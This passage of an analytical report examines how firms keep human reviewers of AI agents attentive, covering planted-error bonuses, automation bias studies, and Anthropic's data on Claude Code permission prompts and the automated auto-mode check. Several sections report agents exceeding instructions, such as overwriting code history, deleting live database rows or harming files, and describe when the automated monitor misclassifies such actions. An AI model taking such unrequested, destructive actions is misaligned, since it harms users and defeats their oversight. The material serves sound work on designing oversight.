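If k is $1, the bonus must be at least $20 when the agent errs 5% of the time and $1,000 when it errs 0.1% of the time. The firm pays the bonus on every correct outcome, including those the agent got right on its own. At the 0.1% error rate, it would spend $1 million on 1,000 proposals to catch one error. Auditing a random tenth of the outcomes and paying only on those doesn't help because the bonus must then be ten times as large.

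In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) present a model that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. They assume that the firm cannot observe effort, and that the reviewer knows how often the AI errs and cares only about money and effort. They also assume that payments cannot be negative, which rules out fines.

Without that last assumption, the problem largely disappears. If the firm could fine the reviewer $1,000 for each missed error, a careful reviewer would never pay a fine and would do the work for an extra $1 per proposal. Few clerks would accept such terms, but the threat of dismissal works similarly if the job pays much better than the alternatives. The firm can also reduce k, and halving it halves the bonus. For example, software that shows the old account number next to the new one makes them easier for the clerk to compare.

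The reviewer's beliefs about the agent matter as much as the true error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how workers' misperceptions of an AI's ability affect their effort. Under the bonus formula, a reviewer who thinks a 0.1% error rate is 0.01% would need a $10,000 bonus instead of $1,000.

The firm compares the bonus with the loss it would prevent. Suppose an error costs the firm $5,000 and a careful reviewer can correct it for nothing.

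| Agent's error rate | Average loss without review | Bonus needed for careful review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250 | $20 | Review |
| 2% | $100 | $50 | Review |
| 1% | $50 | $100 | No review |
| 0.4% | $20 | $250 | No review |
| 0.1% | $5 | $1,000 | No review |

The firm gives up on review when the error rate falls below about 1.4%, even though $1 of effort would prevent more than $1 of loss at any rate above 0.02%. A more accurate agent can also leave the firm worse off. The firm pays $20 per proposal at a 5% error rate and $50 at 2%. It would rather keep the 5% agent than switch to any agent with an error rate between 0.4% and 5%.

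Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, draws the same conclusions from Bastani and Cachon's research. A rational firm may limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar effect in investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay more to make effort worthwhile.

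The magazine also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. For example, suppose an agent errs on 0.1% of bills overall, but all its errors are on the 2% of bills with new bank details. The error rate on those bills is 5%, so by the formula, a $20 bonus is enough to make the clerk check them. Averaged over all bills, the bonus costs 40 cents instead of $1,000.

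### Planting known errors

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy for cases where nobody can predict the errors. The firm picks a small share of proposals at random, say 5%, and replaces the agent's output with something it knows to be wrong, such as an invoice with an altered account number. It tells reviewers how common these planted errors are and what bonus it will pay for each one they catch, but not which proposals contain them. It pays nothing extra for reviewing ordinary proposals. Because reviewers must decide how carefully to check a proposal before they learn whether its error was planted, they have a reason to check every proposal carefully.

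In Yin and colleagues' model, the reviewer adds effort until the cost of a little more equals the extra bonus they can expect from it. That expected gain is the bonus times the share of planted errors times the increase in the chance of catching one. The agent's own error rate is not part of this calculation. If a reviewer can only be either careful or careless, the bonus must be at least k, the cost of being careful, divided by the share of planted errors. With a k of $1 and a share of 5%, the minimum bonus is $20.

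Planting errors makes care more likely to be rewarded. With a 0.1% error rate and no planted errors, care affects the outcome of one proposal in 1,000. If 5% of proposals contain planted errors, care affects about 51 in 1,000. This would cut the necessary bonus from $1,000 to $19.63, even if the firm still paid for every correct outcome. The rest of the saving comes from no longer paying for work the agent got right. A $20 bonus paid only for catching planted errors costs an average of $1 per proposal, which is what the reviewer's effort is worth.

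Other schemes can also avoid the $1,000 payment. The table assumes k is $1, the agent errs 0.1% of the time, and a careful reviewer catches every error.

| What the firm pays for | Size of bonus | Average cost per proposal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct outcome | $1,000 | $1,000 | Rewards the reviewer for the agent's accuracy |
| Every correct outcome, with 5% planted errors | $19.63 | $19.63 | Still mostly rewards the agent's accuracy |
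| Each planted error caught, with 5% planted | $20 | $1 | Reviewers may recognise planted errors |
| Each real error caught | $1,000 | $1 | The reward is rare, and invites fraud |
| A run of 1,000 correct outcomes | $1,582 | $1.58 | The firm has to find out about every error |

Paying $1,000 for each real error caught would cost no more on average than paying $20 for each planted one, but a clerk who reviews 48 bills a day would earn the $1,000 only about once a month. With planted errors, the same clerk would earn $20 two or three times a day. Rewarding real errors would also let a dishonest clerk slip a bad bill into the queue and collect $1,000 for catching it.

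The bonus for a long run works because a careless reviewer has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 proposals without an error. This is consistent with Yin and colleagues' proof that any payment based only on final accuracy grows without limit as the AI improves. The proof assumes that the firm keeps the same payment rule, whereas this firm could lengthen the run as errors become rarer. The scheme's practical problem is that a firm may never hear about some errors, or may hear about one early in the run, after which the reviewer has nothing left to gain.

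Adding 53 planted errors to 1,000 real bills also takes nearly nine hours of a reviewer's time, which costs about $530 at $60 an hour. The payment system must block any planted bill that a careless clerk approves, or the test itself will cause a loss.

Reviewers who can recognise planted errors have no reason to check anything else. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend reusing the AI's own past mistakes, because these look like real errors. For invoices, the firm would have to change the dates and reference numbers, and a clerk might still remember the supplier. The disguise can be imperfect, though. A $25 bonus is enough to motivate checking if a clerk looking at an ordinary invoice still believes there is a 4% chance that it is planted.

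Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulations, on tasks such as estimating public opinion from a survey. For the same statistical precision, their method cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey data and about 70% less on protein data. However, the simulated reviewers chose their effort according to the model's assumptions about people, so the results can't show whether real people would respond to the bonus.

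### Evidence from airport and cancer screening

Airports have planted fake threats in baggage scans for decades. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener presses a button to report the threat and then learns that it was fake. Airports use the results mainly for training, feedback and assessment, so this experience is better evidence about practice and attention than about bonuses.

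People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they are trying to find them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in simulated luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Errors would be even rarer for someone reviewing an agent with a 0.1% error rate.

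Even trained staff miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new US security officers on simulated bags. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of bags contained a threat, and the officers got no feedback. In the fourth block, half of the bags contained a threat, and the officers learned after each bag whether they had been right. They detected a larger share of the threats in this block. They also did better in a fifth block, where threats were rare again, than in the first three. A short burst of frequent targets with feedback may help keep reviewers alert afterwards. But every officer went through the blocks in the same order, so ordinary practice may explain part of the improvement.

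In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a US hospital over nine months, so that cancers remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 mammograms as a separate set, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) attributed these misses mainly to people wanting more evidence before they report a target, rather than being less able to see it. Someone who has approved 500 good bills in a row needs more convincing that the next one is bad. Planted errors can counteract this, but a reviewer who reports more bills will also report more good ones. If each false alarm costs $40 to sort out, ten more per 100 bills would add $4 to the average cost of a review.

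Money can help as well. In *Homo economicus in visual search* (2009), Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona varied how often targets appeared and how much people earned or lost by detecting or missing them. Detection fell as targets became rarer, but a larger reward for finding them restored it. This supports the idea of a bonus for catching errors, although people in such experiments learn within minutes how much they earned by being careful.

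Nobody has published good evidence on whether planted X-ray images help screeners catch real weapons, because real weapons are too rare for detection rates to be measured. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got fake weapons and explosives past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although US airports already used planted images. At least one of those failures happened during a pat-down, which planted images don't improve.

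### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people check less. He paid 181 professional recruiters their usual hourly rates, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

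Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to get recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, a practically perfect one, or no AI. He told them how accurate their AI was and let them practise with feedback. The main results cover the last 32 applications, for which recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

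| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds spent per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent far longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, which fits the contracting paradox. The evidence that they also made better decisions is weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, those with the 75% AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

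The recruiters also did worse than the better AI would have done alone. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reports that this AI was right 85% of the time, while the recruiters who could overrule it were right about 74% of the time. With the 75% AI, the recruiters' changes made almost no difference. If the aim is accuracy, a firm would do better to use the 85% AI without a recruiter than to choose a worse AI that keeps the recruiter attentive.

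Collins also doubts that the accuracy figures caused the difference in behaviour. The instructions said that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the worse one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Recruiters may have reacted to this wording. If so, a firm might keep its reviewers more alert by describing its agent less enthusiastically.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a smaller effect on effort in an online experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, could look them up on Google, and saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the drop was small enough that showing them the AI's full estimate was still best. Their bigger mistake was giving the AI's estimate too little weight, mainly because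 they overestimated their own judgement.

The best arrangement in that experiment let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. People did about as well on those cases without seeing the AI's estimate as with it. Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the effect of replacing their 2024 model with a leading model from mid-2026. People would still get some of the statements, but accuracy would be only negligibly higher than if the AI decided them all.

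Neither experiment closely resembles the review of an agent's payments. The participants had little information that the AI lacked beyond what they could find in a quick search, whereas a clerk can phone the supplier. An AI that is wrong 15% of the time also leaves far more errors to find than a good agent would. The experiments are better evidence about how people divide their attention than about whether a firm needs a reviewer.

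### Paying people to think for themselves

The recruiters earned a bonus for accuracy whether or not they followed the AI. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tested whether a bonus for independent work would change that behaviour. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves.

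A third of the participants earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. Another third earned 3 pence for a correct answer and 3 pence more if they had chosen to solve it themselves. The rest also earned 3 pence for a correct answer, but their bonus for solving it themselves was 6 pence and applied only to photographs on which the AI had low confidence.

| | No bonus for independent work | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
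|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer outright, but the bonus on every photograph also encouraged cheating. People offered that bonus chose to "solve" a photograph and then submitted the AI's answer 38% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. A firm that pays clerks for each comment they add to an approval should expect a similar result.

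The targeted bonus worked best on the photographs where people had an advantage. Its effect on overall accuracy is less certain. Holstein and colleagues report that the one-point gain is statistically significant, but with 60 people per group and about 25 photographs per person, a difference that small could easily arise by chance. The targeted bonus also slowed people down and made the work more demanding. People offered it gave about 15.4 correct answers each (accuracy multiplied by photographs completed), compared with 16.3 in the group without a bonus. A firm with a long queue might therefore prefer no bonus, while a firm that cares mainly about a few expensive errors might prefer the targeted one.

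A firm could use the same approach with an agent by offering a bonus for catching errors in bills that have new bank details or that the agent flags as doubtful. The bonus should depend on the clerk giving evidence of a check that the agent could not have provided, such as what the supplier said on the phone. Otherwise, a clerk can collect the bonus by copying the agent's explanation.

### Giving the reviewer real authority

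Decision authority can motivate reviewers, as money can. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider a firm that can give the final decision either to an AI or to an employee. The AI's choices are closer to what the firm wants, but an employee with the final say has more reason to investigate the options, because what they find will affect the decision.

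Athey and colleagues show that a firm that needs that effort is more likely to leave the decision to the employee, invest less in the AI's reliability and adopt an AI that may be biased. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) uses hiring to explain the role of bias. A manager who disagrees with an AI's choice of candidates has to read the applications to make a case for someone else, but has no such reason to read them if the AI shares the manager's tastes.

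This resembles Bastani and Cachon's conclusion that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI, but their reviewer is motivated by money, whereas Athey and colleagues' employee cares about the decision itself. A doctor may care which treatment a patient gets, and a hiring manager will have to work with whoever gets the job. A clerk who pays forty suppliers probably doesn't mind which of them gets paid, so authority alone will give the clerk little reason to phone them.

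A bonus for correct outcomes also works less well when a manager can overrule the clerk. If the manager overrules nine in ten of the clerk's refusals, careful review changes the outcome only a tenth as often, so the bonus has to be ten times as large to have the same effect. But a clerk with the final say can block good payments, much as the recruiters rejected good advice. One compromise is to let the clerk's refusal hold a payment until somebody obtains independent evidence, such as a delivery record.

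### When the reviewer cannot find the error

A bonus can make people try harder, but it can't give them knowledge or evidence they don't have. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments and found that pay most often improved performance in tasks where extra effort helps, such as clerical work or remembering items. It made little difference when a problem was too hard for extra effort to solve. Accountability probably has the same limit, since the students it helped in the flight simulator had instruments to check against.

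The bonus formula leads to the same conclusion. If a careful reviewer catches only a share d of the errors, a bonus for correct outcomes must be at least k / (p × d). Suppose the agent errs on 5% of bills and the clerk sees only the agent's summary, which reveals one error in twenty. The minimum bonus rises from $20 to $400, and a clerk who earns it still misses 95% of the errors. Giving the clerk access to the warehouse's records would help much more than raising the bonus.

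Planted errors can help a firm tell whether reviewers miss mistakes because they aren't trying hard enough or because they lack the time, information or skill to catch them. The firm could double the bonus for a random half of its reviewers for a month. If they catch more of the planted errors than the other half, effort was part of the problem. If they don't, the firm could give some reviewers more time, better records or training and see which helps. It should check each type of error separately, because a bonus may get a clerk to catch every duplicate bill but not help the clerk spot a forged one.

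### How reviewers lose skill

A reviewer who can spot an agent's errors may lose that ability within a few years. Experience helps people resist bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

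| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists look equally competent as long as the AI is right, so a firm that measures only overall accuracy may not notice that its reviewers have become less able. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. The experiment didn't follow the radiologists over time, so it can't show that using AI reduces skill.

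*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. It compares 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, some in the three months before the centres introduced AI to help doctors find polyps and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to point out growths. But the study was retrospective, so other differences between the two periods, such as a change in the mix of patients, may explain part of the fall.

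AI can also prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17% lower on later tests of understanding, reading and debugging code. Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions by hand learned more than those who delegated the work. A clerk who starts the job as a reviewer may never learn what an ordinary bill from each supplier looks like.

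*The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much work people must do themselves to keep their skills. In its basic version, reviewers learn only from cases the AI gets wrong. Let f be how fast they learn from those cases and g how fast they forget. The share of cases they must work on themselves to stay equally skilled is

g / (f × p + g).

If f is ten times g, the share is 33% when the AI's error rate is 20%, 83% when it is 2% and 98% when it is 0.2%. The paper estimates that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive input from the AI. A hospital would then save little by using the AI.

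This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. *The Institutional Window* also finds that if reviewers learn something from checking correct output, the necessary share still rises as the AI improves, but much less. If they learn a tenth as much from a correct case as from an error, the share in the same example never exceeds half. A clerk who processes a bill from start to finish probably learns something from it whether or not the agent would have made a mistake.

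### What practice costs

A firm can preserve reviewers' skill by having them do some of the work without the agent. Suppose processing a bill by hand costs $30 of a clerk's time and reviewing the agent's proposal costs $10. Processing a tenth of the bills by hand then adds an average of $2 per bill. If this keeps the detection rate at 90% rather than 70%, it saves an average of about $18 per bill when the agent errs on 2% of bills and each missed error costs $5,000. If the agent errs on only 0.2% of bills, the saving is about $1.80, which is less than the added $2.

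With rotation, each clerk could process bills by hand one day in ten and review the agent's proposals on the other nine. In ten days a clerk would process 16 bills by hand and review 432, so the manual work would cover less than 4% of bills and add about 71 cents to the average cost of a bill. Rotation also keeps people available who can do the work if the agent breaks down. Giving all the manual work to a few clerks would preserve more of each one's skill, but the firm would have to send those clerks the difficult cases and keep them from leaving.

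Some skills need more practice than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Even pilots who rarely practised could still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. For clerks, this suggests spending practice time on deciding whether a bill is genuine, and very little on typing in its details.

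Rotation during the day is also meant to limit tiredness. Under EU aviation rules, people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should not normally look at images for more than 20 minutes without a break of at least ten minutes from that task. A firm that copied this rule would lose up to a third of each reviewer's time at the queue, though the reviewer could spend those ten minutes phoning suppliers.

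Planted errors can provide some of the practice more cheaply. An agent with a 0.2% error rate makes two errors in 1,000 bills, which is too few for a clerk to learn from. If planted errors make up 5% of the queue, the clerk sees about 50 more and can find out immediately which ones they missed. In the example where f is ten times g, this would cut the share of cases that clerks must work on themselves from 98% to 66%, provided a planted error teaches as much as a real one. Clerks who see only planted errors may become good at finding those and miss a new kind of fraud, so the firm has to keep adding fresh examples.

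## What firms and users do with approval steps

Software developers began using agents at scale before most other workers, so the best records of how people treat approval steps come from coding. Companies that sell coding agents provide much of this data.

### How often a person takes part

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

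Anthropic suggests two reasons for this gap. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Claude Code records show that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

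Experienced users may interrupt more because they watch the agent and step in when it goes wrong. As Anthropic acknowledges, they may also give it harder tasks, which need more input. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also come from users discovering the setting that allows it, since Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time.

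The 73% is an upper bound. When Anthropic's staff checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. For example, a transcript might contain a customer's message that the agent was only moderating. Claude could also miss a review that happened later in the customer's own software. It could not reliably tell real actions from tests, so some of the financial trades in the sample may never have happened.

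The sample also counts calls, not agents or firms, so a coding job with 400 file edits carries 400 times as much weight as an invoice agent that makes one payment. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. Anthropic could not link the calls into whole sessions, so it cannot tell whether the person who gave an instruction was still there forty steps later.

A firm worried about losses would need to know what share of irreversible actions a person approved, which cannot be calculated from the two percentages. The sample contained about 8,000 irreversible calls and about 270,000 calls with no apparent human involvement, and the second group could include all of the irreversible calls or none of them.

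### From a prompt for each action to an automated check

In early 2026, Claude Code still asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which attributes this to approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention when they have to approve many steps that are almost all harmless. Users who tired of approving requests could confine the agent to a sandbox, which took effort to maintain, or turn off every prompt, which left them with no protection.

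In March, Anthropic added an option called auto mode, in which a second AI system allows or blocks the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because developers can see and undo the edits later. Riskier actions, such as shell commands, go to a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking. Anything it flags gets a slower review. The reviewing system sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

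When Claude Code's automated check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually either finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user for permission. After a false alarm, the agent can therefore often try again without taking up a person's time. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's own employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

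Auto mode's check did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. It missed nine of them (17%), and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, is not permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode was no "drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

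Five months later, on 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions for individual subscribers and businesses on the Team plan, unless they had already set a different default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that Enterprise customers, and customers using Claude through its programming interface or a cloud provider, kept manual approval for the time being so that their administrators could review the change. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the computing the check uses, while human reviewers still have to be paid.

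The delay for larger businesses was short. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, terminal and VS Code sessions on any plan now start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onwards. That version was out by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the new default. A firm that updates the software and changes no settings therefore gets the automated check. Its administrators can still restore manual approval, switch auto mode off, or require a person's approval for particular tools. In late October Anthropic began extending the new default to most of its other apps, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before their organisations switched.

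### How people answer the prompts

By August, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. They may have stopped reading the prompts, but a good agent would also have a high approval rate because it makes few requests worth refusing. Users' settings are better evidence that they found the prompts a nuisance. As of June, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule to approve certain shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% of users had at least once bypassed all permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

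Independent research also finds that people often approve actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than others. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, so the survey does not show that knowing the risks makes people careless. Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site and did not aim for a representative sample.

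A developer has good reasons to read an agent's code more closely than its commands. The code stays in the product, and colleagues may ask who accepted it. Most commands leave no trace, and the few that do damage look much like the rest. Wu and colleagues also cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who would give AI less autonomy on tasks where they were responsible for the outcome. These answers describe preferences rather than behavior, but they fit the idea that accountability makes people check.

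Sometimes a person could not judge a request even with full attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. The paper gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the file contains. A prompt that listed the files about to be deleted would be much easier to judge.

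These reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to measure how dangerous automatic approval is. Automatic approvals account for 80 of the reports, or 28%. In Claude Code, about a quarter of sessions run without prompts. If that rate holds across all sessions, 28% is close to the share one would expect if prompts made no difference. The comparison is rough because the reports cover other products too.

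For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely practitioners checked a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, its possible consequences and how much time they had. The researchers warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. If a product turned those approvals into a permanent rule, the rule would still apply when the user was no longer tired.

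### The test with a planted command

Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous commands by having a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, which ran in a purpose-built environment, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

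Anthropic's counts also show how far the two checks overlapped.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed, where a second opinion would have been most useful. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. In the starting case of the cost rule, a reviewer who performs this poorly saves $13.60 per proposal when working alone, but only 57 cents when reviewing only what the automated check allowed.

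Detection of the dangerous command also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but so could differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Randomizing when the dangerous command appeared would separate the two explanations, but Anthropic does not say how it chose the timing.

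The bigger problem is that the testers had nothing to lose. They were not working on their own code, and nobody had told them that guarding the system was part of the job. People who know that a machine is disposable may reasonably approve a command that would alarm them at work. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a fair estimate for someone who sees prompts as an obstacle to another task. It is weak evidence about an accounts clerk whose job is to check payments, who has the supplier's records open and who earns a bonus for each planted error caught.

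Anthropic also sells the product, wrote the rules that its automated check applies and judged which commands counted as dangerous. The check would have an advantage if those commands resembled its rules. Anthropic also published no false alarm rate for this experiment, and the detection rate is hard to interpret without one, because a system that blocked everything would score 100%. The March results offer some reassurance on both points, since an earlier version of the check caught 83% of the real oversteps while blocking few harmless actions. Human detection would also have to rise more than sixfold to close the gap.

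Another experiment suggests that weak approvals also occur outside programming and outside Anthropic. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studied people without professional software backgrounds who supervised an agent doing everyday tasks. The agent sometimes did more than the user had requested. Some participants approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others wrote rules in advance in plain language. Salerno and colleagues report that, among the 113 participants, the written rules stopped less of this overreach than either alternative, and that a person explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up. Rules can refer a decision back to the user, in which case their protection depends on the user's attention.

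### What happened after firms dropped the prompts

Anthropic reports that business users on its Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the main code. If removing the prompts caused the whole increase, a developer whose work is worth $500 a day gives up $125 of it by answering them, or $1.25 per prompt if there are 100. At a 13.6% detection rate, the prompts would be worth answering only if more than about one in 540 involved a $5,000 mistake.

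But adoption was not random. Developers who already submitted a lot of code had the most to gain from auto mode and may have switched first. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of value, because a developer can split the same work into more of them. Each pull request still needs a review, so some of the checking may have moved from the approval prompt to a colleague. That review is not always thorough. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which changes written partly by AI received fewer recorded reviews and comments than changes written only by people.

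Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026, using accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded only the sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

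This comparison depends on what the safety system flags. Suppose both modes cause serious harm in 63 of every 100,000 sessions, and the system flags all of those. If it flags 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions but 2,600 of every 100,000 automated ones, then 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged automated sessions involve serious harm, even though the two modes are equally safe. People may also choose manual approval when more could be damaged, and Anthropic recommends it for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. To measure the effect on accidents, a firm would have to assign similar projects to the two modes at random and count the harm in all sessions.

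### What a rejected plan may mean

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which is plausible. A plan comes once, in ordinary language, before the agent has done much work. It also concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone else. Wu and colleagues found that developers intervened when agents misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than requested. Users can spot all three problems in a plan, but may see none of them in a single shell command.

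Users may reject a plan that contains no error because they prefer a different method, want a smaller first step or have changed their mind after seeing it. People who ask for a plan may also have harder tasks or be more careful than other users. Someone who rejected 39% of plans at random would catch 39% of the bad ones but also reject 39% of the good ones. The rejection rate shows that people use plan approval to steer the agent. To measure how well they detect errors, researchers would have to plant known mistakes in some plans and compare how often reviewers reject those with how often they reject sound ones.

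People who reject a bad plan may still defer to the agent on finer choices. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to analyse data and recommend whether to continue a policy. Four analytical decisions each had two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

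The analysts also rarely acknowledged the agent's influence. When justifying their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Since neither option was wrong, the trial doesn't show that the analysts missed errors, and accepting a good argument is often sensible. But a firm that requires plan approval to get an independent judgement may be getting only a person's restatement of the agent's judgement. Htin's idea of having reviewers record their own judgement first would help, as would having the agent present the options without recommending one.

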